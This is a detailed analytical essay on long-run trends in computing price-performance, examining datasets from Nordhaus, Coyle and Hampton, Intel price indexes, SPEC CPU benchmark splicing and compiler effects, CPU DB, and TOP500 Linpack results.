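The first four long-run rates are measured from the 1940s or soon after, and Wikipedia's from around 1961. Tenfold growth in 5 years is 58% a year, and tenfold growth in 7.7 years is 35% a year. The ranges in brackets are 95% bootstrap intervals, found by refitting the trend many times to random redraws of the same machines. They measure how much the result depends on which machines are in the sample, but not whether McCallum's figures are right.

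The two estimates of about 5 years for a tenfold gain count as little more than one piece of evidence, because both rely on Moravec's data. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 5.6 years is better evidence, although AI Impacts suspected that even the more independent series drew on similar sources. Over 60 years, a tenfold gain every 5 years amounts to 12 orders of magnitude, while one every 5.6 years amounts to 10.7, a difference of about a factor of 20.

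The series that share Moravec's data disagree about the period before the 1940s. Muehlhauser and Rieber's figures rise tenfold in about 20 years, while Nordhaus's 2001 figures get slightly worse. One possible reason is that Koh and Magee analysed only machines that outperformed all earlier ones, so their series could not fall.

The slower growth in FLOP/s is harder to explain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a machine's FLOP/s rises as its MIPS to the power of 0.89, so FLOP/s should grow a little more slowly than MIPS. This alone would lengthen the 5.6 years to about 6.3. The rest of the gap to 7.7 may arise because the FLOP/s series covers different machines.

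Wikipedia's table shows the price of FLOP/s falling much faster, but AI Impacts gave it little weight. The table had only two entries from before 1990, while Sandberg and Bostrom had hundreds. For years when no machine could reach a gigaflop, the editors calculated the cost of enough machines to total one. Many entries had no citation, or one too vague to check. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying to substantiate the 2015 price and couldn't. That price was less than a tenth of any it could find elsewhere.

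An error of that size affects the recent trend more than the long-run one. Raising the 2015 price tenfold increases the time per tenfold gain from 3.9 to 4.2 years over the long run, and from 3.2 to 3.8 years since 1997. The revised recent figure would be consistent with the other series, which all show 3.5 to 4 years for their latest periods.

These recent rates were already out of date for some hardware. In a later update, AI Impacts found that the cheapest FP32 performance would take 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold at the rate seen in prices from about 2011 to 2017.

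### A missing unit of time

AI Impacts also noticed that the vertical axis of Nordhaus's 2001 chart differed from other sources by a factor of about ten million. The chart supposedly gives the price of one MIPS of computing power, but Nordhaus explains in the same draft that he calculated a cost per instruction by spreading a machine's yearly cost over 2,000 hours of use.

This probably accounts for the gap. That draft puts annual interest and depreciation at 40% of the purchase price and spreads them over 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds. Each dollar of purchase price is therefore multiplied by 0.40 and divided by 7.2 million to give a cost per second, which makes the figures 18 million times smaller. For example, a hypothetical $1,000 PC rated at 2,000 MIPS costs 50 cents per MIPS to buy, but about $0.00000003 per million instructions to own. Nordhaus's text gives the cost of computing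 in 2001 as around $0.0000001 per MIPS, which makes sense only as the cost of a million instructions, with running costs included.

The mislabelling does not affect growth rates, because multiplying every value by the same number leaves the slope of the logarithms unchanged, but it would cause errors if the series were joined to another one. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* offers a spreadsheet copy, which a program extracted from the tables in the PDF. Its compilers checked only that a graph of the copy looked like the original, and they warn that they did not investigate the discrepancy. Anyone who copies such data should first calculate one machine's value by hand and compare it with a second source.

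### Coyle and Hampton's extension to 2022

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), the economists Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's work to newer processors. They wanted to know whether slower progress in computing could explain why productivity growth had slowed in many countries since the mid-2000s.

One later study spliced together scores from three generations of SPEC's CPU tests. For example, it linked the 2017 and 2006 integer speed tests through a Cisco server that scored 9.86 on the 2017 test and 83 on the 2006 test, a ratio of 8.4. SPEC says that no formula can convert scores between its 2000 and 2006 versions. Each link depends on a single machine, so if that machine happens to suit one version of the test, the whole series jumps at that point.

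Prices came from PassMark, TechPowerUp and CPU-World, three websites that list processors. PassMark shows only current prices, so Coyle and Hampton collected old copies of its list from the Internet Archive. For a machine with several processors, they multiplied the price of one by the number of processors, which probably overstates the cost. They found prices for only about 4% of their performance records, between 204 and 299 for each test.

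The working paper's results are changes in base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100, although it labels them with a per cent sign. A listed fall of "19.5" a year is therefore a fall of 1 − 10^(−0.195), or 36%. The table converts all the results to ordinary percentages.

| Fall in real cost of computation a year | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, integer throughput | 44% | 22% | 11% |
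| CPUs, integer speed | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| CPUs, floating-point throughput | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| CPUs, floating-point speed | 30% | 17% | 15% rise |
| CPUs, average of the four | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| GPUs, FP32 | – | 28% (from 2006) | 17% |

At these rates, computation became about 15 times cheaper over the whole period when measured by floating-point speed, and 530 times cheaper when measured by integer throughput. Throughput improved more because chip makers were adding cores. Hampton (2023) rounds these figures to between 10 and 1,000 times in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*.

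The near-standstill after 2015 depends heavily on floating-point speed. Without that measure, the average fall is 9% a year instead of 3%. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and shortages during the pandemic may have pushed up the cost of machines that do well on this test. But floating-point speed rose about 14% a year in their full sample. If the machines with known prices improved at the same pace, their prices must have risen by about 31% a year. This looks more like a shift towards expensive servers in the sample than the same kind of chip rising in price.

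The result also depends on the years in which the trend is allowed to change. Coyle and Hampton used 2005 and 2015 in their main analysis, then tried 2006, 2013 and 2017 instead. With the second set of dates, the average cost falls by 29% a year until 2006 and by 25% a year from 2006 to 2013. It then rises by nearly 5% a year until 2017 and falls by 14% a year after that.

Coyle and Hampton conclude that progress in computing slowed too late to explain the slowdown in productivity. Their working paper dates the computing slowdown to the mid-2010s, while the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), dates it to 2010, "but not earlier". Their main table fits neither date very well, since the average yearly fall had already halved after 2005. The alternative dates support their conclusion better, because they make the change in 2006 small. It seems fairly safe to say that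 CPU progress slowed at some point in the 2010s, but there is too little data to identify the year.

#### Adding GPUs and the cloud

Many users moved work from CPUs to GPUs in these years, so Coyle and Hampton also built combined indexes, using GPU data from Epoch AI. Nobody had figures on how much computing each type of chip did, so they tried three assumptions:

- If GPUs did 1% of computing in 2006 and their share grew by 10% a year, they reached about 5%. The combined cost then falls by 4% a year after 2015.
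- If the share grew by 30% a year, it reached about 50%, and the cost falls by 17% a year.
- If the share followed that of GPUs in the TOP500 supercomputers, it reached 45%, and the cost falls by 13% a year.

In the second case, CPUs hardly got cheaper, but the combined index still falls slightly faster than the GPU index alone because its weights change. Suppose a unit of computation costs 100 on a CPU and 20 on a GPU, and neither price changes. If the GPU share goes from 10% to 50%, the average cost still drops from 92 to 60. This is a real saving for someone whose program can move to a GPU, but most programs can't simply move. The index also mixes measured speeds for CPUs with theoretical peaks for GPUs. The range from 4% to 17% therefore mostly reflects different assumptions about what people use computers for.

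Hampton reports that Amazon's hourly UK prices for two popular sizes of cloud server, adjusted for the performance improvements Amazon announced, were less than a tenth as high in 2022 as a decade earlier. Prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, so part of the drop may reflect thinner profit margins and not better hardware. They have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel similarly warn that a change in chip price trends, even over moderately long periods, need not mean a change in the pace of technology.

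### When Intel's list prices stopped falling

Coyle and Hampton say that official statistics missed much of this progress, because the US producer price index they used fell only about threefold between 2000 and 2022. But that index covers "other semiconductor devices", including parts such as wafers and heat sinks. The official index for microprocessors fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, faster than Coyle and Hampton's estimate for about the same years. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel explain why the microprocessor index later became inaccurate in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017).

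The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the index with a matched-model method, which follows the price of each chip for as long as it is on sale. Suppose a chip with a performance score of 100 costs $300. A year later it still costs $300, and a new chip with a score of 200 sells for the same price. Buyers can now get twice the performance for the same price, but the index doesn't change because no chip's price has changed.

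The method had worked while Intel cut the prices of old chips to keep them competitive with new ones. Within a year of release, Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001. It did the same for about 60% of chips from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012. Intel may have decided to earn more from older models, or it may have begun giving large customers discounts that the lists don't show. Outsiders can't tell which, because Intel doesn't publish what customers pay.

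Byrne and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing different chips with each other. They matched Intel's price lists to SPEC scores for 177 desktop chips and, for each pair of neighbouring years, fitted

ln price = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

The coefficient d gives the change in price for a chip of the same performance. The preferred estimate uses only the first four quarters of each chip's life, when the list price is most likely to be close to what people pay.

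| Fall in microprocessor prices a year | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Adjusted for SPEC score, first four quarters | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Adjusted for SPEC score, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Adjusted for specifications, first four quarters | 41% | 18% | 14% |

Applying the matched-model method to Intel's lists produced price falls of 50%, 23% and 5%, almost the same as the official figures. This is strong evidence that the method caused the apparent slowdown.

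The method in the bottom row is close to that of the economist Kenneth Flamm, whose 2015 study adjusted for technical specifications such as clock speed and found that price declines had slowed sharply. Byrne and colleagues object that such an adjustment misses most of the later gains, because clock speeds stalled after 2004 while Intel kept improving its chips in other ways. They seem right, and Nordhaus had made much the same point about the official computer indexes.

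Flamm also doubted that Intel gave hidden discounts, because he found no break after 2006 in the relation between Intel's list prices and the prices on a retail website. Byrne and colleagues reply that discounts for large manufacturers would not show up in retail prices, and they point to a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007. Their method doesn't depend on hidden discounts, because it leaves out old chips whether Intel discounted them secretly or sold few of them.

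However, the yearly falls varied widely around the 42% average. The yearly coefficients for 2009–13 imply falls of 35%, 64%, 36% and 22%. Without the 64% fall, the average would be 32%, and the 22% fall is the smallest in the series from 2000.

The average list price of new chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, while performance rose by 29% a year after 2004. Together, these rates imply that price per unit of performance fell by about 31% a year. The regression gives a steeper fall because fast chips carried a large premium. In 2009–13, a chip with twice the score cost about six times as much. When a speed that was once top of the range becomes ordinary, the premium disappears and the price of that speed drops steeply. Nordhaus divides cost by performance, as do Coyle and Hampton, so the 31% is the fairer comparison with their figures. It is still well above the 13% to 22% that Coyle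 and Hampton found for 2005–15, perhaps because their sample consists mainly of higher-end servers.

Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope for better economic times ahead* reports that Byrne and colleagues left open why the official price of computers didn't fall quickly too if processors kept getting cheaper so quickly. They suspect that the computer index has measurement problems of its own. Another part of the answer may be that the processor made up only about a quarter of the price of a computer like Nordhaus's 2005 Dell. A 42% fall in the processor's cost would have lowered the price of the whole machine by only 11%.

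## SPEC CPU results and Stanford's CPU DB

Nordhaus used SPEC scores for part of his record after 1993, and Byrne, Oliner and Sichel built their price index for Intel chips on them. The scores are unusually well documented, but they do not form one series, because SPEC has replaced its set of test programs six times and scores from different sets are on different scales. Scores also depend on the compiler, the software that translates a program into a processor's instructions. Compilers have made some tests run many times faster on unchanged chips.

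SPEC dates from 1988, when buyers could hardly compare one maker's figures with another's. Henning (2021), in *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?*, describes a minicomputer vendor's 1985 performance report, which gave times for 50 Fortran programs on five of the vendor's own models. The vendor had altered several of the programs without explaining how. Two of them finished in zero seconds because the compiler had removed calculations that served no purpose.

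### How a machine gets its score

SPEC distributes its tests as source code, and most of them come from real applications, such as a chess engine, a Python interpreter and an ocean model. The tester compiles each program and runs it either three times, keeping the median time, or twice, keeping the slower time. SPEC's tools check that the program produced acceptable answers, then divide the time on a fixed reference machine by the time on the tested machine. In an example from SPEC, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run one program and the tested machine took 2,956, giving a ratio of 12.70.

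The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios:

score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

For example, ratios of 2, 4 and 8 give a score of 4. The choice of reference machine doesn't affect the comparison between two computers on the same suite. If the reference machine had taken twice as long on one program, that program's ratio would double for both computers, and both scores would rise by the same percentage.

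SPEC CPU has separate scores for speed and throughput, and for integer and floating-point programs. The throughput test runs many copies of a program at once, and testers are not allowed to let the compiler split a copy across several cores. The speed test runs one copy, which testers may split into threads (parts that run at the same time), so a speed score doesn't necessarily measure the performance of a single core. For example, SPEC (2021) lists an integer speed score of 11.80 from a run with 32 threads.

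Each score also comes in a base and a peak version. For base, the tester must use the same compiler settings for all programs in the same language. For peak, the tester can tune the settings for each program and can also recompile a program using data on how it behaved in an earlier run. The difference can be small. When the chip maker Ampere tested a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, in February 2026, SPEC (2026) recorded an integer throughput of 4.80 for base and 4.89 for peak.

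Most results come from companies that sell the hardware. SPEC states in its rules that it has no independent auditor and assumes testers are honest. It relies on disclosure and review by other members. According to Tom's Hardware's *New server-focused SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarking suite*, the committee includes Intel, AMD, IBM, Arm and Nvidia, so competitors check each other's work. A published result must list the hardware, compiler and settings in enough detail for someone else to buy the parts and repeat the test. Companies may publish results elsewhere without review, but any SPEC member can then demand the full data file, and the company must provide it within ten working days.

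SPEC CPU results are a poor sample of the processors people own. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* breaks down 9,161 integer speed results from 2017 to 2024 by processor family. Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC, which are mainly server lines, account for 99% of them. Only 34 are for Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7, and seven are for AMD's Ryzen.

### Why a new suite breaks the series

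SPEC has named its seven CPU suites after the years 1989, 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006, 2017 and 2026. It replaces them because computers outgrow the test programs and compiler writers learn the programs' weaknesses. Raw scores cannot be compared across suites. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, found average integer speed scores of 12 on the 1995 suite, 1,321 on the 2000 suite, 45 on the 2006 suite and 9 on the 2017 suite. Scores fell after the 2000 suite because SPEC changed the reference machine and the scale, not because computers became slower.

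Rescaling scores between suites is not easy, because the programs change as well as the reference machine. A processor with a large cache (fast memory on the chip itself) may do well on one set of programs and less well on another. Only a C compiler and a Perl interpreter were in all four integer suites from 1995 to 2017, and SPEC updated their code and workloads during that time.

CPU 2026 came out in May 2026, and SPEC (2026) says it has 52 tests, up from 43, and more than twice as much source code. ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* (2026) counts 38 new tests and 14 that SPEC kept but updated. SPEC dropped the Perl test, so the C compiler test is the only one left that goes back to 1995. The new reference machine is a Lenovo server with a 32-core Ampere eMAG chip from 2018. It is faster than the old one, so the same computer normally gets a lower score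 on the 2026 suite than on the 2017 suite. SPEC gives no formula for converting scores between the two suites.

SPEC also considered llama.cpp and whisper.cpp, which run language and speech models on ordinary processors. Both are fast largely because they use code written for particular chips. Tom's Hardware reports that SPEC rejected them because portable versions behaved too differently from the real programs. The new suite includes a neural translation program, but the suite's scores are a poor measure of how well CPUs run current AI software.

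Under SPEC's published timetable for retiring CPU 2017, vendors could submit results for either CPU 2017 or CPU 2026 until 10 August 2026. From then until 2 November, any CPU 2017 result had to come with a CPU 2026 result for the same machine, and SPEC was to retire the old suite by 16 November. The rule should give researchers more machines with scores on both suites, which they can use to link the two sets of results. But vendors could use different compilers and tuning for each suite, so the ratio between a machine's two scores will partly reflect differences in software.

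### How CPU DB joins the suites

A group at Stanford University collected processor data for three decades, then released it as a free database. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) describes 790 processors from 17 makers, beginning with Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. The database lists clock rate, transistor count, chip area, voltage and cache sizes, along with SPEC scores where they exist. Outsiders could submit new processors and corrections, which the group reviewed before adding.

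To splice all scores onto the 2006 scale, Danowitz and colleagues used systems with scores on two suites and took the geometric mean of the ratios. Suppose three machines have old scores that are 110, 125 and 140 times their new ones. The conversion factor is then

(110 × 125 × 140)^(1/3) = 124.4

and dividing any old score by 124.4 puts it on the new scale.

This conversion can misplace a single machine by more than 10%. If the machine with the ratio of 110 scored 2,200 on the old suite and 20 on the new one, the conversion gives it 17.7, which is 12% too low. If the machine with the ratio of 140 also scored 20 on the new suite, its old score was 2,800 and the conversion gives it 22.5, which is 13% too high. The two machines tie on the new suite, but their converted scores differ by 27%, or about two years of progress at 13% a year.

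These errors partly cancel out in a trend across many machines, but an error in the factor shifts every score on one side of the join. With only these three ratios, a 95% confidence interval for the factor would run from about 92 to 168.

Real conversions use more machines, though fewer than the number of results suggests. Furman's 2021 Virginia Tech thesis, *iLORE*, repeated the method and extended it to the 2017 suite. The link from 2006 to 2017 used 31,858 overlapping records, which covered only 71 distinct processors. Wang and colleagues then compared the single factor with a regression that also used the old score and features such as the number of cores. R² here is the share of the variation in new scores that each method predicts.

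| Link | Multiply old score by | Distinct processors | R², single factor | R², regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2000 | 10.822 | 28 | 0.782 | 0.889 |
| 2000 to 2006 | 0.006 | 65 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
| 2006 to 2017 | 0.118 | 71 | 0.825 | 0.802 |

The regression does better on the two older links and slightly worse on the newest, so Wang and colleagues kept the simple method. A score of 10 on the 1995 suite converts to 10 × 10.822 × 0.006 × 0.118 = 0.077 on the 2017 scale. The middle factor is worth recalculating before reuse, because 0.006 could be rounded from anything between 0.0055 and 0.0065, an error of up to 8%.

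The newest link looks fairly solid. Dividing by 8.5 is the same as multiplying by 0.118, and the single Cisco server that one study used for the same link gave a ratio of 8.4. Shape of Code fitted a curve to 780 systems that had run both suites:

2017 score = 0.15 × (2006 score)^0.94

This converts a 2006 score of 20 to 2.5, compared with 2.4 using the single factor, and a score of 80 to 9.2, compared with 9.4. Furman warns that the method works far less well for the other kinds of SPEC score, which is a reason to be careful with spliced series for throughput or floating-point speed. Robert Munafo's web page *The SPEC Benchmarks* also offers conversions between suites, but Furman notes that Munafo bases each factor on a single machine.

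CPU DB no longer seems to be maintained. Furman described it in 2021 as a source for trends up to 2014, and its conversion factors stop at the 2006 suite. Furman's own database, iLORE, combined CPU DB's records with data from SPEC, TOP500, Intel and AMD. In 2021, it held records of 4,454 processors and 76,264 SPEC results. iLORE also has gaps and duplicates. About 760 of its processor entries are incomplete, and updating it requires matching new results to processors by hand.

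### Faster transistors or better designs

Danowitz and colleagues wanted to know how much of the progress came from faster transistors and how much from better ways of arranging them. Ideally they would have rebuilt old processors with modern manufacturing and tested them. Instead they estimated what would happen, using the delay of a simple circuit called an inverter when it drives four others like it. Different kinds of circuit speed up by similar proportions as manufacturing improves, so the delay of one can stand for all of them:

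new clock rate = old clock rate × (old gate delay ÷ new gate delay)

Suppose an old chip scores 1 and has a gate delay of 200 picoseconds, while a new chip scores 100 and has a gate delay of 20 picoseconds. Rebuilt with the new transistors, the old design would run ten times as fast and score about 10. The remaining factor of ten comes from better design and software.

Main memory has improved much more slowly than processors, so increasing the clock rate tenfold would not normally raise the score tenfold. Danowitz and colleagues therefore assume that the rebuilt chip also gets four times as much cache for each doubling of its clock rate. They ignore delays in the wires between circuits, which they call slightly optimistic. Both assumptions increase the share of the gain attributed to transistors rather than design.

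"CPU DB: Recording Microprocessor History" concludes that transistors and design contributed nearly equally to performance gains since the Intel 386 of 1985. Design and software together account for about a hundredfold improvement. Better compilers also raise SPEC scores, and the method cannot separate their effect from that of better hardware design.

As a check, Danowitz and colleagues compared the adjusted scores with Pollack's rule, under which performance grows with the square root of a design's complexity. By this rule, doubling the complexity should raise performance by 41%. In CPU DB, doubling the chip area is associated with 38% higher performance, and doubling the number of transistors with 29%. They call this close agreement, which is a fair description of the area result but overstates the match for transistors.

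Clock rates rose 200-fold from the 386 to the Pentium 4, much more than faster transistors alone would have allowed. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that without changes in design, processors in 2012 would have run at only about 500 megahertz. Designers had divided the work on each instruction into more and shorter steps, from two in the 386 to over 30 in a late Pentium 4, so that less of that work had to fit in each clock cycle.

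This used a lot of power. The energy a chip needs to switch its circuits grows with the square of the voltage, and its power also grows with the clock rate. Makers had lowered voltages, but not fast enough to make up for the higher clock rates and the denser circuits. Power per square millimetre rose more than 32-fold between the 386 and 2005. Makers then gave up on ever shorter steps and put several cores on each chip instead. Averages from Wang and colleagues for the machines in SPEC's results show the change:

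| Suite | Average clock rate, MHz | Average number of cores |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 319 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 2,220 | 2.4 |
| 2006 | 2,519 | 8.3 |
| 2017 | 2,571 | 16.5 |

Danowitz and colleagues date the stall in clock rates to 2000 and the limit on power to about 2005. Transistors kept getting faster after that, but designers used the gain to do more work in each cycle. Single-core performance kept improving up to 2011, even at the same clock rate and cache size, partly because of changes such as extra arithmetic units.

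### Compilers tuned to the test

Some of that improvement came from compilers. One of the 12 integer programs in the 2006 suite, libquantum, spends most of its time in a small loop that a compiler can rewrite to run much faster. Danowitz and colleagues found that its score on one generation of Intel chips rose 18-fold between 2008 and 2012, with no change in the hardware.

The geometric mean reduces one program's effect on the overall score but doesn't remove it. If one program out of 12 runs 18 times faster and the other 11 don't change, the score rises by 27%, because 18^(1/12) = 1.27. With an arithmetic mean, it would rise by 142% if all 12 ratios started equal. SPEC dropped libquantum from the 2017 suite, and Wang and colleagues found no other program with a comparable influence.

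Automatic parallelisation is a harder problem, because the rules allow it. The compiler looks for parts of a program that several cores can work on at once. Danowitz and colleagues warn that many scores that people treat as single-core results came from such runs. Wang and colleagues report that by the 2017 suite, 99.93% of speed results used some form of parallelism.

It is hard to tell how much this raised the scores. In a regression by Wang and colleagues, results with the parallel setting are about nine times as high as those without it, for the same number of cores. But the regression does not control for the date, and the setting was rare in the 1990s and almost universal by 2017, so the figure includes much of the general progress over those years. Running a single copy of the throughput test, where parallelisation is forbidden, measures one core more cleanly. The technology site ServeTheHome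 does this in its own tests, but vendors' published throughput results normally use all the cores.

In February 2024, SPEC ruled that a version of Intel's compiler had sped up one benchmark program, which converts XML documents into other formats, by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". It attached a note to each affected result and said it would publish no more results with that optimisation. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) gave an early count of the affected results, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* later put the number at more than 2,600. Most were for Intel's Sapphire Rapids server chips.

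ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares a flagged Sapphire Rapids result with one for a slightly faster successor that used a newer compiler without the optimisation. The newer machine scores higher on nine of the ten integer programs but clearly lower on the XML program. ServeTheHome estimates that the optimisation raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. Even a 5% rise would require a 63% gain on the XML program alone, since 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63. The flagged results are still in SPEC's database, so anyone who downloads it has to filter them out.

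The rules for CPU 2026 define such tricks in more detail. SPEC calls an optimisation a "benchmark special" if it is so narrowly tuned to a SPEC program that it could not reasonably be expected to help independently written software. The rules forbid recognising a test by its name, building parts of its source code into the compiler, or using facts that could only have come from the test. A vendor can defend an optimisation by showing that it speeds up at least one independent, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the medians of ten runs. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, the committee has to use its judgement.

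The 1.75% threshold seems low. An optimisation that doubled the speed of a SPEC program and sped up one outside program by 2% would normally be allowed unless someone could show that it relied on information from the test itself. But a higher threshold could exclude legitimate compiler improvements, many of which are small and help only some programs.

Compilers have already changed CPU 2026 scores. In the week of the suite's release, ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared two versions of LLVM, a widely used free compiler, on the same three computers. The newer version raised integer throughput by 3.9% to 6.5% and floating-point throughput by 1.5% to 7.9%. Most integer programs hardly changed, but one that searches encrypted data ran 63% faster on the Intel machine, 90% on the AMD and 129% on the Nvidia.

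That program is one of 14 in the integer throughput suite, so by itself it would raise the overall scores by about 3.6%, 4.7% and 6.1%, which is nearly the whole integer gain on all three machines. Nothing suggests that the compiler's developers broke the rules, and ServeTheHome could not find out which change was responsible. But a researcher who compared a 2026 result with one from 2028 could easily mistake such a gain for better hardware. SPEC publishes the time for every program, so researchers can leave out an outlier and check whether the trend remains.

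### Growth before and after 2004

Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to spliced base scores for integer speed, with t as the number of months since August 1995:

ln score = 2.69 × t^0.25 − 9.14

On this curve each doubling takes longer than the one before. The growth rates in the last column follow from the doubling times.

| Doubling completed in | Months it took | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | 13 | 90% |
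| March 2004 | 29 | 33% |
| November 2010 | 45 | 20% |
| October 2020 | 66 | 13% |
| April 2027 (projected) | 78 | 11% |

The early rates are probably too high, because the formula makes growth infinitely fast at the starting date, whatever the machines of 1995 were like. Henning's paper allows a rough check without splicing. He ran the 1989 suite on one core of a 2021 Intel Xeon and estimated a score of 17,826, where 1 is the speed of a VAX-11/780. A Sun workstation from 1989 scored just over 10. The gain over those 32 years was therefore at most about 1,780-fold, or 26% a year.

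The curve doubles ten times between April 1996 and October 2020, a gain of about 1,000-fold. That would leave only a 1.8-fold gain for the remaining seven or eight years, most of them in the early 1990s, when processors were improving quickly. The comparison is loose, because Henning had to modify the old programs and used one core and a free compiler, while the newer scores are vendors' best efforts with many threads. Even so, the comparison gives good reason to ignore the first few years of the curve.

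The curve doubles three times from August 1998 to March 2004, which is about 45% a year. It doubles four more times by October 2020, or 18% a year. The annual growth rate of single-thread performance therefore fell by more than half, and by even more if extra threads inflated the later scores.

The curve can't show whether the slowdown began in 2004, because its shape only allows a gradual slowdown. Other evidence suggests a later date. Furman describes a chart by Karl Rupp, with data to 2020, in which single-thread performance follows a clear exponential trend until around 2010 and then slows. This fits CPU DB's finding that single cores were still improving in 2011. Better designs seem to have made up for part of the loss of clock speed for several years.

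The Shape of Code data run to 2024 and agree with the most recent rates. A straight line fitted to the 9,161 results rises by 0.003 points a day, or 1.1 points a year. That is 12% a year for a machine that scores 9, close to the average on the 2017 suite, and 8% for one that scores 14. CPU 2026 is too new to show a trend.

Shape of Code also examined what was behind the recent gains. In its fitted model, the score grows with memory bandwidth to the power of 0.72 and with clock rate to the power of 0.2. Clock rates in the sample vary by a factor of 2.8, which changes the predicted score by only about 22%. Memory bandwidth varies by a factor of 2.7, which doubles the predicted score. But newer processors generally come with newer memory, and the model has no term for the date or the cache size. A family name such as Xeon Gold also covers several generations of chip. Some of the apparent benefit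 of faster memory may therefore come from better cores and larger caches.

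## TOP500, the ranking of supercomputers

TOP500 covers supercomputers, whereas SPEC's results cover off-the-shelf computers. TOP500 scores go back to 1993 and come from a test that has hardly changed, so researchers don't have to link scores from different tests to compare years. The list is incomplete because owners choose whether to submit a machine, and many of the largest are missing.

### How Linpack produces a speed

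The test behind the ranking is High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves n equations in n unknowns using FP64 numbers. The equations are dense, meaning that nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The program subtracts multiples of the first equation from all the others so that the first unknown disappears, then does the same with the second, and so on. When m equations remain, one such step takes about m² multiplications and m² subtractions. Adding up 2m² for every m from 1 to n gives roughly ⅔n³, so

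speed = (⅔n³ + a much smaller term in n²) ÷ running time

Blue Gene/L solved a system of 1.77 million equations, whose coefficients filled 25 terabytes of memory. Under the formula, this counts as 3.7 billion billion operations. At the machine's recorded speed of 280.6 trillion operations a second, the run must have taken about 3.7 hours.

The formula credits the same number of operations for a given problem size, whatever the machine did, so a program that took a shortcut would get credit for operations it skipped. TOP500's rules forbid two such shortcuts. Testers may not use fast matrix multiplication methods such as Strassen's, which need fewer than ⅔n³ operations, or solve the equations in lower precision and then refine the answer. They can otherwise tune the program as they like. After solving the equations, the program puts its solution back into the original ones and checks that the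 remaining error is as small as 64-bit arithmetic should leave.

The main fields in the list are:

- Rmax, the best speed measured on Linpack, which decides the rank.
- Rpeak, the theoretical peak. TOP500 (2026) calculates it from the advertised clock rate and warns readers to allow for the higher turbo rate when they work out a machine's efficiency.
- Nmax, the number of equations in the run that gave Rmax. A related field, N½, gives the size at which the machine reaches half that speed.
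- Power in kilowatts, which is often blank. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh in June 2026, has no figure.
- Cores, which mixes different things. In machines with GPUs, the list adds the GPUs' multiprocessors to the CPU cores, so a "core" in one machine may do far more work than in another.

Units need checking before these tables are merged. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) labels its main speed column in teraflop/s, but the numbers are in petaflop/s, so using the label would understate every machine's speed by a factor of a thousand. The TOP500 table for the HPCG test lists Linpack speeds in petaflop/s beside HPCG speeds in teraflop/s.

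### How a machine gets on the list

The ranking began as a one-off exercise for a small conference in Mannheim in June 1993. The organisers compiled a second list that November for a conference in the United States. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), they found comparing the two lists so useful that they continued. They have published a list every June and November since, and the list of November 2026 is the 68th.

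Owners or manufacturers run the test themselves and submit the result through a web form. The editors can ask for verification and remove entries they consider invalid, but they don't rerun the test. This process is weaker than SPEC's, in which competitors review results before publication. However, the test program includes an accuracy check, and an implausible speed would stand out against the machine's theoretical peak.

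A machine stays on the list with its old score until faster ones push it out or its owner retires it. Owners can also submit a better result for a listed machine. The score of El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, rose 3.8%, from 1.742 to 1.809 exaflop/s, while its listed core count rose 2.7%. The list therefore covers the machines in use at a given date, and most of them are several years old.

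### LineShine, from datasheet to measured speed

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, has been first since June 2026. It has no GPUs, so its core count means what it seems to mean, and the peak follows from the formula for a single chip:

13,789,440 cores × 1.55 GHz × 128 operations per cycle = 2.736 exaflop/s

No whole number other than 128 reproduces the listed peak. The same calculation gives 32 for Japan's Fugaku, which also uses only CPUs. For El Capitan it gives 138.2, which doesn't match anything in the hardware because the machine has different kinds of cores.

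At 304 cores per processor, LineShine has 45,360 processors, each with a peak of 60.3 TFLOP/s. That peak is nearly twice the native FP64 speed of Nvidia's Rubin, because GPU makers now give more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, attributes the LineShine processor's speed to its vector units, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once.

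The machine reached 80% of this peak on Linpack but only 0.8% on HPCG, so an average core did 103 operations per cycle on Linpack and one on HPCG.

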